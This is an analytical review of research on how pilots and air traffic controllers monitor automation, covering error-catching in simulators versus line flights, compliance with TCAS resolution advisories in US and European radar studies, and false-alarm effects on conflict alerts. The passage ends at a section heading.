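Dismukes and Berman also traced the consequences of 518 deviations on 31 of the flights. In 460 cases (89%) they found no effect beyond a weaker safeguard. Twelve deviations led to further errors, and 44 led to what auditors call an undesired aircraft state, such as a wrong speed, a wrongly set system or too little fuel in reserve. Only 10 of those 44 were monitoring deviations. When a crew forgot the call at 1,000 feet, the autopilot levelled the aircraft anyway. Pilots almost never experience a bad result from a skipped check, which is why the habit persists.

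### Do crews catch more errors in simulators?

Dismukes and Berman compare their 18% with two earlier figures. Klinect, Wilhelm and Helmreich (1999) reported that crews caught 36% of errors in line audits covering 314 flights. Thomas and Petrilli (2006) reported that crews in a flight simulator detected and actively managed 63%.

The simulator figure is the highest of the three, which suggests that simulators overstate how well crews catch errors. Dismukes and Berman argue that simulations do not fully reproduce the pressures of an airline's working day or its opportunities for error. Pilots also expect something to go wrong in a simulator, so they have more reason to check each other's work.

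The size of the difference is hard to interpret because the studies counted different things. The 1999 audits recorded 1.84 errors per flight, while Berman recorded 15 deviations. If crews in the audits caught 36% of their errors, they caught about 0.7 per flight, whereas 2.7 deviations per flight were corrected on the flights Berman watched. Berman's flights look four times better by number of corrections but half as good by percentage, because he recorded many more small deviations that nobody bothered to correct.

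The share of errors caught also depends on the mix of errors. For primary procedures alone, crews on Berman's flights caught 35%, almost exactly the figure from the earlier audits. The two figures are hard to compare, though, because the earlier audits also had an unusual mix. Intentional noncompliance made up 54% of their errors, and crews have little reason to correct something they meant to do. If crews corrected none of it, they must have caught about 78% of the remaining errors, which is more than the 63% caught in the simulator. That assumption is extreme, but it shows that whether crews catch a larger share of errors in the simulator or in the field could depend on whether intentional noncompliance is counted.

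"Detected and actively managed" may also cover more than "caught and corrected". The two field figures differ by a factor of 2.0, while the simulator and audit figures differ by a factor of only 1.75, so differences in counting could plausibly account for the whole gap. Simulators probably do overstate error-catching, but nobody can estimate by how much from these three studies. A firm estimate would require the same observers to apply the same definitions in both settings.

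The evidence for relative validity is better. Captains who were monitoring caught 27.9% of the deviations that first officers made while flying, whereas first officers caught only 12.1% of captains' deviations. Earlier simulator experiments had found a difference in the same direction, with captains more willing to challenge first officers than first officers were to challenge captains. Pilots on their first day together also made more deviations per flight (18.6 compared with 13.9), which Dismukes and Berman describe as consistent with the simulator study by Thomas and Petrilli.

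### The 2013 working group

Sixty flights with one observer are a small sample. *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) draws on much more evidence. A joint group of regulators, manufacturers, airlines, pilots and researchers wrote it for the FAA. The group combined summary data from 9,155 audited flights worldwide with 734 ASRS reports, 26 accidents and 20 major incidents. It also read over 2,200 narratives by observers from flights on which they had rated the crew's use of automation as poor, marginal or outstanding.

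The group selected the accidents and incidents because they involved control of the flight path, so its percentages do not apply to accidents in general. Each of the 26 accidents accounts for about four percentage points. The group coded what investigators had written and did not reanalyse the events.

**Over-reliance.** Pilots were judged overconfident in the automation in roughly a quarter of the accidents, and "out of the control loop" in more than half. These judgements were made with hindsight and are open to the same objection as the complacency code in ASRS. Line observers code hazards, errors and aircraft states but not confidence, so the closest evidence from normal flights is in the narratives. The narratives suggest that crews commonly skip or shorten cross-checks of entries, but that this rarely leads to a problem with the flight path.

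The sources seem to disagree here, since the working group treats failures of cross-checking as a factor in accidents, but both can be true. A cross-check helps only when an entry is wrong. Line audits consist almost entirely of flights where the entry was right, while accident files contain the few where it was wrong and nobody noticed. Neither source reports how often a wrong entry gets through when crews skip the check compared with when they do it, which would be the most useful figure.

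**Mode confusion.** An autopilot has many modes, such as holding an altitude or descending at a set speed, and a pilot who is mistaken about the active mode will be surprised by what the aircraft does. The working group says in its main text that mode selection errors featured in 27% of the accidents, or about seven of the 26, but in its appendix it says that investigators identified such errors in only two accidents and in none of the major incidents. These statements are hard to reconcile, so the 27% figure is unreliable.

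Pilots reported several mode selection errors to ASRS. The group explains that investigators may lack the data to identify such errors, whereas pilots know which mode they meant to select. In the narratives, the use of modes contributed to more than 40% of the poor or marginal ratings in the climb and in the descent and landing. Because this is a share of badly rated performances rather than of flights, it also cannot show how common mode confusion is.

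The narratives show, as accident files could not, that crews who made all the required callouts and cross-checks still had trouble with modes. The crews who avoided it anticipated what a mode would do next and briefed each other beyond what the procedures required. Counting skipped checks, as Berman did, therefore measures only part of good monitoring.

More than 60% of the accidents involved an error in manual handling or flight control, a category that includes wrong flap and power settings as well as poor flying by hand. Investigators found errors such as incorrect recovery from a stall, while pilots reported turning the wrong way or making an arithmetical mistake. Only mismanaged thrust appeared in every source. Almost every organisation the group interviewed mentioned a possible decline in hand-flying skill, but few had direct evidence, because airlines do not usually collect data on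 it.

An approach is unstabilised if the aircraft's speed, path, thrust or configuration is outside set limits close to the ground, and airlines generally require the crew to abandon it and go around. In the audits, only 3% of crews with unstabilised approaches went around, and 98% of those crews exceeded some limit during the go-around, such as the maximum speed for the flaps. Most of the crews who continued the approach landed without exceeding any limit. Dismukes and Berman had seen the same reluctance to go around in a smaller sample, in which eight of the nine crews who were unstabilised at the final decision point landed anyway.

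The frequency of reports to ASRS can also mislead. Almost 60% of the 734 reports involved an aircraft straying sideways from its route. The working group plotted these reports by month and found a peak around the end of 2005, when Atlanta and Dallas/Fort Worth had introduced new satellite-era departure routes that crews had trouble flying. A large part of what looked like a general weakness may have come from new procedures at two airports.

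### Automation dependence since 2013

Later documents from aviation authorities are mostly about dependence, where pilots rely on automation so much that they are unwilling or unable to do without it. Dependence overlaps with poor monitoring but is not the same, because a pilot may watch the autopilot closely and still be unable to fly well by hand.

A working paper for the 2019 assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, proposed that states identify automation dependency and take steps against it, and sought recommendations for maintaining pilots' manual skills (ICAO, 2019). *ICAO Study*, by Massy-Beresford and Broderick, reports that an ICAO working group then studied the matter and found that training and guidance had not kept pace with cockpit technology, and that many pilots relied too much on automated systems and had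 weak basic hand-flying skills. This agrees with the direction of the 2013 findings, but "many" is not a rate that can be compared with a laboratory result.

RASG-PA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), a safety advisory for the Americas, cites an airline industry survey to support the view that dependence on automation may erode manual skill. It also acknowledges that fatal accident rates have fallen as new cockpit technology has been introduced. *Participation in ICAO Personnel Training and Licensing Panel (PTLP)* (Straume, 2026) lists reviewing automation dependency and possible ways to reduce it among the panel's tasks.

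### Failures that observers do not see

Line observers almost never see automation fail, so they measure monitoring rather than failure detection. Berman watched 60 flights, about 120 hours in total, and Dismukes and Berman note that none involved a sudden threat such as a false stall warning or a loss of flight instruments.

The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group reports aircraft malfunctions on 20% of the normal flights in the larger audits, compared with 15% of the accidents and over half of the major incidents. The category covers faults in any system. It includes known defects with which the aircraft was allowed to depart, but counts other malfunctions only if the crew detected them. Because the 20% figure leaves out failures that the crew missed, it cannot yield a miss rate like those from the experiments.

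The nearest thing to a failure that observers regularly see is automation working correctly but following an outdated plan. Air traffic controllers often change a route, speed or runway after the crew has programmed it, and the crew then has to intervene. Such changes appeared in 16% of the narratives about poorly rated crews in the descent and landing, and something went wrong with the flight in more than 90% of those cases. The working group attributes the poor ratings more to weak knowledge of the automation's modes and poor control of speed and height than to skipped procedures.

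The audits may understate over-reliance on automation, because observers gave poor ratings to crews who intervened badly but not to crews who let the automation fly an inefficient path. Letting it continue seemed to be the accepted response. One airline had found this costly enough to train its pilots to intervene.

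## Pilots' obedience to automated warnings in simulators and in flight

Observers on airline flights rarely see automation mislead a crew, but experimenters can arrange it. In 1998 Mosier, Skitka and Heers had airline pilots fly a simulated "glass cockpit", in which computer screens replace most of the dials. Some of the automation failed without an alert, so pilots could notice the fault only by checking other information. The pilots also received a false engine-fire message while the other engine indications remained normal. Missing a fault that had no alert was an omission error, and shutting down the healthy engine was a commission error.

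Summaries of the study usually give an omission rate of about 55% and report that nearly all the pilots shut down the engine. Making some pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of their group, were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. But Mosier and colleagues found this only in a later analysis, and careful pilots may be more likely to describe themselves as accountable.

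When the pilots explained their decisions afterwards, about two thirds of them, according to the figure usually quoted, remembered cues that they would have expected in a real fire but that had not been there. This is a problem for incident reports because a pilot who acted on a false message may sincerely report that other instruments confirmed it, and an analyst would then see a reasonable decision instead of a commission error.

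### The same events with and without an aid

All the pilots in that study had automation, so it could not show whether they would have missed fewer faults without it. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999 to settle this. Eighty students kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red zone. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them which button to press.

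There were 100 events over about 67 minutes. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid could make both kinds of mistake, and that the gauges and the map were always right.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 events the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | none given |
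| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 (94%) | 71.9 (82%) |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The difference in the top row is the strongest evidence in these experiments that automation causes omission errors, because both groups faced the same events. Most students also made commission errors. Of the 39 students in that analysis, only one rejected all six wrong instructions, and nine followed all six.

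The aid still helped overall. Students who had it gave about 11 more correct responses on the events it handled properly and about 6 fewer on the 12 it got wrong. At those rates, an aid that was wrong about one time in five would have brought no benefit if students had relied on it just as much. They might have relied on it less, since students who thought the aid was less reliable followed fewer of its wrong instructions. On average, though, students already underestimated its reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%, and they still followed most of its wrong instructions.

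Airliners have two pilots, so Skitka also tested whether a second person helps. In the experiment, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, with the co-pilot doing multiplication problems to simulate other duties. Participants missed 31% of the unannounced events and followed 54% of the wrong instructions. Working in pairs made no significant difference to either rate, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to every instruction. Teaching students about the two kinds of error reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not reduce omission errors. Skitka reports that the bias also persisted in a parallel study with pairs of pilots, although that study did not test pilots working alone for comparison.

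### How a resolution advisory works

Radar records how airline pilots respond to automated instructions from the traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which large passenger and cargo aircraft worldwide must carry. Nobody systematically records how pilots respond to false fire messages.

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders, the radio devices that report an aircraft's altitude, and estimates how soon each one will be at its closest. If a threat develops, TCAS issues a traffic alert, and the pilots look for the other aircraft. If the threat becomes more urgent, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or change vertical speed. A climb or descend advisory requires a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. A level-off advisory requires the crew to stop climbing or descending, and under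 some weaker advisories they only have to avoid certain vertical speeds.

TCAS times its advisories on the assumption that the pilot will begin to respond after 5 seconds and change the aircraft's vertical speed with an acceleration of 0.25 g, a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. This is known as the standard pilot model. A quarter of a g is about 8 feet per second squared, and 1,500 feet per minute is 25 feet per second, so an aircraft in level flight needs about 3.1 seconds to reach the required speed once the pilot has started. If the pilot starts after d seconds, the height gained t seconds after the advisory, once the aircraft has reached full speed, is

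h = 25(t − d) − 39 feet,

where the 39 feet is the height lost to the gradual start. With the assumed 5-second delay, the aircraft has moved 336 feet after 20 seconds. A pilot who takes 10 seconds to react has moved it only 211 feet. Analysts count a near mid-air collision when two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally, so five seconds of hesitation can use up more than the whole vertical margin.

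Pilots do not have to follow every advisory, and the exceptions vary. US guidance allows them to disregard an advisory if they believe following it would endanger the flight, or if they can definitely see the aircraft that caused it and stay clear of it. The international rule is stricter, according to *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017), a study by the European air traffic management organisation EUROCONTROL. Even with the other aircraft in sight, pilots should follow every advisory unless doing so would put their own aircraft at risk.

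### Compliance in US radar recordings

Londner and Moss (2017), in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, analysed recordings from 2008 to 2016 by radars near large US airports. They selected 80,955 encounters in which the first advisory was to climb or descend, so the results do not cover other kinds of advisory. Such encounters make up about 31% of the recordings.

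The researchers counted a pilot as complying if the aircraft reached a vertical speed of at least 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds, about a quarter of the speed TCAS commands. The radars updated only every 4.6 seconds and recorded altitude in steps of 25 or 100 feet, so a stricter definition would have been hard to apply. Most pilots who met the threshold went well beyond it, with average peak rates of 1,622 feet per minute in climbs and 1,308 in descents.

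By this definition, pilots complied in 56% of encounters. Londner and Moss then used a Bayesian network, a statistical model of the direct dependencies between variables, to find what predicted compliance. They found five predictors. The two strongest were whether the advisory required reversing the aircraft's vertical direction and whether the aircraft were approaching parallel runways. The others were the type of advisory (climb or descend), the distance to the other aircraft and the aircraft's vertical speed.

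| Pilots who complied | All encounters | Excluding parallel approaches |
|---|---|---|
| All advisories | 56% | 62% |
| Climb | 44% | 58% |
| Descend | 77% | 69% |
| Advisory reversed the current direction | 29% | 47% |
| Advisory did not reverse it (calculated from the other figures) | 71% | 68% |

This pattern comes partly from the definition of compliance. An aircraft already descending at 1,000 feet per minute satisfies a descend advisory even if the pilot does nothing. Parallel approaches are the clearest case, because the aircraft are descending to land. Pilots on these approaches complied with about 89% of descend advisories but only about 7% of climb advisories, as calculated from the published proportions. Many of those who complied with descend advisories may just have continued their landing. To comply with a climb advisory, pilots would have had to abandon the landing, since guidance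 from IATA, the airlines' trade association, calls for a go-around when an advisory requires a climb in landing configuration.

Pilots on parallel approaches also have good reason to doubt the advisory, because they often have the other aircraft in sight and TCAS tends to issue unnecessary alerts during these approaches. Londner and Moss cite an analysis of US radar data in which 51% of advisories came when the aircraft were already safely separated by 500 feet of altitude. Such an advisory is a nuisance alert, which meets the system's criteria but gives the crew no useful information. Olszta and Olson examined 36,689 US advisories to find out how often TCAS conflicts with normal and safe vertical spacing, as a step towards reducing unnecessary alerts.

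Londner and Moss's own data also point to this. When pilots did not comply, unusually many aircraft passed each other 500 or 1,000 feet apart, which are standard separations, so controllers had apparently already put a safe distance between many of them.

Low compliance could still be dangerous if pilots ignored the advisories that mattered, so Londner and Moss simulated almost four million encounters designed to be hazardous. They measured the benefit of TCAS by the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near mid-air collision with TCAS divided by the probability without it. In one version of the simulation, pilots complied with 66% of climb and descend advisories whatever the circumstances. In another, compliance also averaged 66% but varied with the circumstances, as the radar data suggested it does. The estimated collision risk was higher in the second version because pilots were less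 likely to respond in the encounters where responding would have helped most.

Londner and Moss's result is a useful warning to anyone who designs a collision avoidance system around an average pilot. It is less reliable as a prediction, because they estimated compliance from mostly harmless encounters and applied the estimate to dangerous ones. Pilots may respond more reliably when they see that another aircraft really is about to hit them than when the geometry is the same but the separation is safe.

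Earlier studies found broadly similar rates. Londner and Moss cite a US estimate of 41% for climbs and 59% for descents, and a European estimate of 59% for both combined. In both US studies, pilots obeyed climb advisories less often than descend advisories, although the newer study found higher compliance with descents than the older one.

### How European compliance changed with the method

*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), a EUROCONTROL report, used radar data from over nine million flight hours in the busiest part of European airspace. *What's Going On Up There?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020), an article on the report's first edition, gave a rate of one resolution advisory per 6,567 flight hours, so a pilot flying 800 hours a year would get one about every eight years.

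The 2022 report covers 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. Its original method checked whether the aircraft had reached the required vertical speed eight seconds after the advisory. By that standard, pilots followed 38% of the advisories, responded too weakly to 24%, flew in the opposite direction to 34% and responded too strongly to the rest. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a joint reminder from the international federations of controllers (IFATCA) and pilots, repeated the 38% and 34% figures and called the trend alarming.

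The 34% is misleading, as the standard pilot model shows. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute, roughly the average in the level-off cases that the report examined more closely, and TCAS tells the crew to level off. A pilot who follows the model exactly waits five seconds and then slows the climb by about 480 feet per minute every second. After eight seconds the aircraft is still climbing at about 650 feet per minute, which the original method classified as flying in the opposite direction.

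Michalski and Drozdowski therefore added a revised method that allows for the five-second delay, the limited acceleration and some error in the radar data. It counts a response as opposite only if the pilot changed vertical speed in the wrong direction. Under this method, the proportion of opposite responses fell to 1%, and the proportion of advisories followed at eight seconds rose to 55%. IATA's *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS)* now recommends that airlines use the revised method.

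| Eight seconds after the advisory | Followed, original method | Followed, revised method | Right direction at any strength, revised method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb (148) | 22% | 30% | 74% |
| Descend (122) | 25% | 34% | 73% |
| Level off (759) | 43% | 63% | 96% |

(The right-hand column adds weak and excessive responses to those that the report counts as followed.)

Compliance with climb advisories in Europe was therefore 22%, 30% or 74%, depending on the definition of compliance. The US figures of 58% for climbs and 69% for descents, excluding parallel approaches, fall within that range, so these studies don't show whether European or American pilots are more obedient. Flying conditions also differed, since the US radars covered the airspace around airports, while two thirds of the European advisories came above 18,000 feet.

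The effect of reversing direction is less clear in the European data than in the American data. With the revised method, pilots who were already climbing followed 40% of climb advisories, compared with 25% for pilots who were descending. Michalski and Drozdowski conclude that compliance is better when the advisory matches the aircraft's current direction. But their results for descend advisories show the opposite, with 37% of descending pilots and 43% of climbing pilots following the instruction. Only 28 pilots were in the climbing group, so this difference may be due to chance. It may also mean that the large US effect came partly from counting aircraft as compliant when they were already moving the right way.

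Michalski and Drozdowski also looked at encounters in which the aircraft passed within one nautical mile horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. Of the 38 that began with a climb or descend advisory, pilots made no detectable response in 26 (68%). That is much higher than the 23% or 24% for all such advisories, but failing to respond is itself a reason aircraft end up close together, so the difference doesn't show that pilots freeze in dangerous situations. The close encounters do show that not every ignored advisory was a nuisance, and in one of them the vertical gap was 24 feet.

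Radar can take up to about four seconds to register an advisory, so pilots had slightly longer to respond than the response time used in the analysis. Radar data also cannot show why pilots did not respond.

### What pilots say about the advisories they did not follow

EUROCONTROL surveyed pilots online for its 2017 study. About 3,800 responded, of whom 1,387 had experienced an advisory in the previous five years. From their answers, EUROCONTROL estimated that pilots do not follow about 11% of advisories. Estimates from its other sources ranged from 1%, based on a keyword search of an airline database, to 35%, based on an analysis that counted every inadequate response.

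Pilots gave 131 reasons for not following advisories, and 59 of these (45%) were that they had seen the other aircraft or were avoiding it by eye. Twenty pilots said the advisory had ended before they could respond, 14 said they were close to the ground, and only six said they did not trust the system. Nearly half of the advisories that pilots did not follow came below 3,000 feet, compared with 13% of those they followed. This fits the explanation that pilots rely on their eyes, because they are more likely to see other traffic at low altitude.

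This explanation is incomplete, however. In the European radar data, pilots also complied poorly with climb and descend advisories at high altitude, where aircraft approach each other faster and are harder to see. EUROCONTROL also describes a crew on approach who did not respond to an advisory because they had misinterpreted their view of the other aircraft.

Pilots' survey answers showed no relationship between the type of advisory and whether they followed it, but radar data showed that they followed level-off advisories about twice as often as the others. The radar data are better evidence here, because a pilot who climbed at 800 feet per minute instead of 1,500 may believe that he followed the instruction. That may also be why the survey's noncompliance rate, 11%, is so much lower than the 45% of advisories that pilots did not fully follow according to the revised radar method.

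### Obeying a false warning and ignoring a valid one

These findings seem at first to contradict the experiments on automation bias, in which pilots in a simulator shut down a healthy engine because of a false message. In flight, pilots often failed to follow correct TCAS instructions. The radar data would refute automation bias if the term meant that pilots obey machines.

The two sets of studies measured different errors, though. A commission error requires a wrong recommendation, and the radar studies did not identify any advisories that would have made matters worse. They show how often pilots followed the system's instructions, but not how often they would have followed a bad one. The same pilot could have both tendencies. Radar recordings of this kind also start with an advisory, so they exclude omission errors, such as overlooking an aircraft that TCAS had failed to detect.

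The circumstances also differed. Pilots rarely if ever see a false fire message, and an engine fire could destroy the aircraft, so acting on the message is a sensible rule even if it fails in a scenario an experimenter designed to defeat it. Pilots know that many TCAS resolution advisories are unnecessary, and they can also consult the controller, the traffic display and the view outside. They may respond less readily to TCAS for the same reason that people respond less readily to any alarm after many false ones.

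Ignoring an advisory may not always be the worse decision, either. A pilot who looks out, identifies the other aircraft correctly and keeps clear of it has checked an automated instruction against independent evidence, which the students in Skitka's experiments failed to do. International rules still discourage this, because the pilot may be looking at the wrong aircraft and the other crew's TCAS advisory may depend on a coordinated manoeuvre.

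The flight data therefore neither confirm nor refute the commission errors found in the simulator. They do rule out the broader conclusion, which some readers might draw from the engine-fire result, that professional pilots follow automated instructions whatever the source.

### Advisories in the simulator

A fairer comparison uses the same system in the simulator and in flight. Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, report experiments in which airline pilots flew a simulator with a full version of TCAS. An air traffic controller directed them through busy simulated traffic arriving at Dallas–Fort Worth, and the experimenters urged them to use their best judgment.

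On average, the pilots complied for 96.6% of an advisory's duration, and they complied fully in 68% of the runs. The two figures can differ this much because a pilot who follows an advisory correctly for all but the last two seconds has a high percentage of compliant time but does not count as fully compliant.

Neither figure measures compliance the way the radar studies did. The 68% is the more cautious one to compare, since complying throughout an advisory should be harder than reaching 400 feet per minute at some point within 15 seconds. It is still higher than the 56% for all the US encounters and about twice the European rates for climbs and descents. The simulator therefore probably overstates compliance, although the mix of advisories could account for some of the difference.

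As with error-catching, one likely reason is that pilots in a simulator expect trouble. Training has a similar weakness when instructors tell pilots that an exercise will include an advisory. In EUROCONTROL's survey, 46% of the pilots who had followed an advisory in flight said that their simulator instructors gave them this advance notice, compared with 58% of those who had not followed theirs. EUROCONTROL infers that pilots respond better if they train without advance notice. That is plausible, but airlines that give no notice may also train their pilots better in other ways.

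Simulators seem to be better at predicting which situations make pilots disobey. Londner and Moss examined reversals of direction partly because Pritchett and Fleming's work suggested that pilots comply more readily with advisories that do not conflict with their current vertical movement. The US radar data showed the same pattern, subject to the reservation about how Londner and Moss defined compliance, but the European data showed it only for climbs.

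Two decades before the US radar study, Pritchett and Hansman (1997), in *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands*, used closely spaced parallel approaches to study pilots who did not follow an alerting system's commands. Pilots agreed with the system significantly more often when the traffic display was consistent with the logic behind the alerts. This suggests that pilots sometimes disobey because they judge the danger from what they can see and reach a different conclusion from the system. Parallel approaches later proved to be one of the two strongest predictors of non-compliance in real traffic.

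Pritchett and Fleming found that changing the traffic display had no significant effect on compliance with TCAS, so the remedy from the earlier experiment did not carry over even to another simulator. *Training pilots for collision avoidance*, however, describes a programme that put pilots in realistic situations where TCAS and the controller gave conflicting information. After the training, pilots complied with TCAS more often in such conflicts. None of these studies tested whether the improvement lasted in airline service.

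Some newer aircraft can fly the advisory automatically. In Pritchett and Fleming's experiments, this raised the proportion of runs with full compliance, but it greatly reduced the time spent in compliance when the advisory told pilots to climb through the other aircraft's altitude. *Attempting to automate compliance to aircraft collision avoidance* reports that pilots in the simulator switched the automatic manoeuvre off when they disagreed with the system, in some of the same situations in which pilots had historically failed to fly the advisory by hand.

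The simulator reproduces at least some of the circumstances in which real pilots disobey TCAS, but compliance rates in the simulator are a poor guide to those in flight. Flight recorders could provide a much closer comparison, because they capture the pilot's response in far more detail than radar. Airlines regularly analyse their own crews' recordings but seldom share the results.

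## False alarms among air traffic controllers and hospital nurses

Many of the collision avoidance advisories that pilots receive are unnecessary, which may be one reason pilots do not always follow them. After many false alarms, people respond to true ones more slowly or not at all, a pattern psychologists call the cry-wolf effect.

Even a very sensitive detector will give many false alarms if the danger it detects is rare. Suppose a detector catches 99% of dangerous situations and sounds in only 1% of safe ones. If one situation in a thousand is dangerous, 100,000 situations will produce 99 true alarms and 999 false ones, so 91% of the alarms will be false. *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) starts from this problem and reports a laboratory study in which people responded more slowly when a smaller share of the warnings was true.

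In the same year, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton reported that most people answered alarms about as often as the alarms were true, a habit called probability matching. If a quarter of the alarms are true, someone who cannot tell which ones and answers a quarter of them at random will miss about three quarters of the real emergencies.

### Compliance and reliance

A person can depend on an alarm in two ways. Compliance means responding when the alarm sounds. Reliance means continuing other work while it is silent, assuming that nothing is wrong. Meyer suggested the distinction in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001). In that paper's experiment, people adjusted only partly to a warning's validity and kept responding to invalid warnings until the end. In theory, false alarms reduce compliance and missed dangers reduce reliance. Omission errors suggest too much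 reliance, and commission errors suggest too much compliance.

Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, cite earlier experiments that broadly support both predictions, including one by Dixon and Wickens in 2006. In their own experiments, student pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a rectangle while watching a small traffic display in the corner of the screen. A new aircraft appeared every ten seconds, and an imperfect alert warned of those that would pass within three miles. The pilots had to click on every aircraft they judged to be a conflict. In the first experiment, with 12 pilots, the alert produced equal numbers of false alerts and misses. In the second, Wickens and Colcombe lowered the alert's threshold so that it gave four false alerts for every miss.

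| Simple on-off alert, 80 aircraft | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts with an alert | 36 | 42 |
| Conflicts without an alert | 10 | 4 |
| False alerts | 10 | 16 |
| Harmless aircraft without an alert | 24 | 18 |
| Share of alerts that were false | 22% | 28% |
| Share of silences that were wrong | 29% | 18% |

Pilots complied less with the second version, as expected from the cry-wolf effect. But they did better at the joystick task and distinguished conflicts from harmless aircraft more accurately, so Wickens and Colcombe concluded that designers can be justified in accepting more false alerts to avoid misses. A cry-wolf effect therefore doesn't always mean that the whole system works worse.

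This change in behaviour accompanied only a small rise in the share of false alerts, from 22% to 28%, but the two figures come from separate experiments, and other differences between them may have contributed. Conflicts also occurred about once every 18 seconds, far more often than any controller or pilot would encounter them.

### Conflict alerts at five American centres

Air traffic controllers use a real version of this alert. A computer predicts the paths of the aircraft on the controller's radar display and marks any two that are about to come closer together than the rules allow. In some facilities it also makes a sound. Some investigators have partly blamed the cry-wolf effect for collisions. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined whether the effect occurs in normal operations.

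The conference paper *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* examined radar tracks surrounding 495 conflict alerts at five en route centres, which handle aircraft flying between airports. It used the tracks to determine whether each alert was true or false, whether an aircraft then changed its path, how long the change took, and whether the aircraft lost the required separation. It counted a change of path as a response by the controller.

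Of the alerts, 45% were false, ranging from 28% at one centre to 58% at another. If controllers learned to distrust the alert, those at centres with a higher proportion of false alerts should have responded more slowly to the true ones or missed more of them. Wickens and colleagues found no evidence of either. Controllers at these centres did leave more alerts unanswered, but this would happen even if they judged every alert correctly. If they ignored all the false alerts and acted on all the true ones, they would leave 28% of alerts unanswered at the first centre and 58% at the second.

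This is the best direct test of the cry-wolf effect in air traffic control, but it compares only five centres. If each centre is one data point, the correlation between false alerts and response times has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant, so a moderate effect could easily go undetected. The centres presumably also differed in traffic, staffing and airspace, and any of these could hide an effect or mimic one. No centre had an alert that was nearly always right. If a false-alert rate of 28% is enough to make controllers wary, the effect may have been similar at all five centres. However, false-alert rates varied much more between the centres than they did in Wickens and Colcombe's experiments, where pilots' behaviour did change.

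Controllers often changed an aircraft's path before the alert activated, because they had already seen the conflict on the display. This protects them from the cry-wolf effect, since earlier false alarms cannot delay a response they have already made. It also leaves fewer cases in which the effect could appear. Those are the true conflicts that the controller had not noticed, which the alert is meant to catch.

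When flight paths made a conflict harder to picture, controllers relied on the alerts more but complied with them less. Greater reliance makes sense, since a controller who cannot easily foresee a conflict has to wait for the alert. The lower compliance is more worrying. Controllers may have looked at the display after the alert, failed to see the problem, and decided there was none. Wickens and colleagues concluded that the alert's algorithm needed no substantial change, except perhaps to help with conflicts of this kind.

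### Alerts that controllers did not need

*Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007), an FAA study from two years earlier, reached a less reassuring conclusion. It matched computer records with recordings of controllers' radio calls for 607 conflict alerts at en route centres and at terminal facilities, which handle traffic near airports. The FAA requested the study after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly to alerts.

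Controllers made no response to 62% of the en route alerts and 44% of the terminal ones. Many of the aircraft were on military or training flights, or had otherwise arranged their paths with the controller in advance. When controllers did respond, they had acted before the alert for 67% of the aircraft. Allendoerfer and colleagues counted both groups as unnecessary alerts, which together make up about 87% of en route alerts (62% plus two thirds of the remaining 38%) and, by the same calculation, about 81% of terminal alerts. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (2008), the same researchers counted only the alerts without a response, giving the lower figures of 62% and 44%.

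Most of these were nuisance alerts rather than false ones. An alert that only confirms what a controller has just done may still have some value as a check.

The voice recordings also show that studies using radar tracks alone can miss controllers' responses. Of the 394 aircraft that received a response, 91% received a traffic advisory or a safety alert by radio, and only 32% received an instruction that would change their path. In many of the other cases, the tracks would show no response. The FAA figures include terminal facilities, so the proportions may differ at en route centres, but controllers probably responded by radio in some of the cases that Wickens and colleagues counted as nonresponses.

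Allendoerfer and colleagues warn that so many nuisance alerts can desensitize controllers and lead to poor responses when an alert is genuine, but they acknowledge that this warning rests on research in other fields. Their own data do not show the effect. None of the 1,573 conflict alerts in their larger sample led to an operational error, the FAA's term for a loss of required separation for which a controller is responsible. That is reassuring but still compatible with a true rate of about one error in 500 alerts. The researchers also inferred that an alert was unnecessary partly from the controller's inaction, so a controller who had stopped paying attention to alerts and was lucky would have produced the same record.

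When controllers acted only after the alert, the median time to a traffic advisory was 78 seconds. In an experiment, such a delay would look like an extreme cry-wolf effect. Allendoerfer and colleagues think that controllers were waiting to see how the situation developed, which is plausible because the aircraft were often still far enough apart to wait. Response times from facilities with few nuisance alerts would be needed to tell whether controllers were waiting for this reason or because they distrusted the alerts.

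The FAA report also applies a threshold from laboratory research, that people do better without an alert whose reliability is below 70%. It argues that air traffic alerts fall far short of this because more than 80% are unnecessary. But these percentages measure different things. Reliability in Wickens and Colcombe's first experiment was 75% because the alert was right about 60 of the 80 aircraft, including those for which it correctly stayed silent. An air traffic system correctly stays silent about nearly every pair of aircraft in the sky, so its reliability in that sense could be above 99% even if four in five alerts were unnecessary.

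### Almost every alert false

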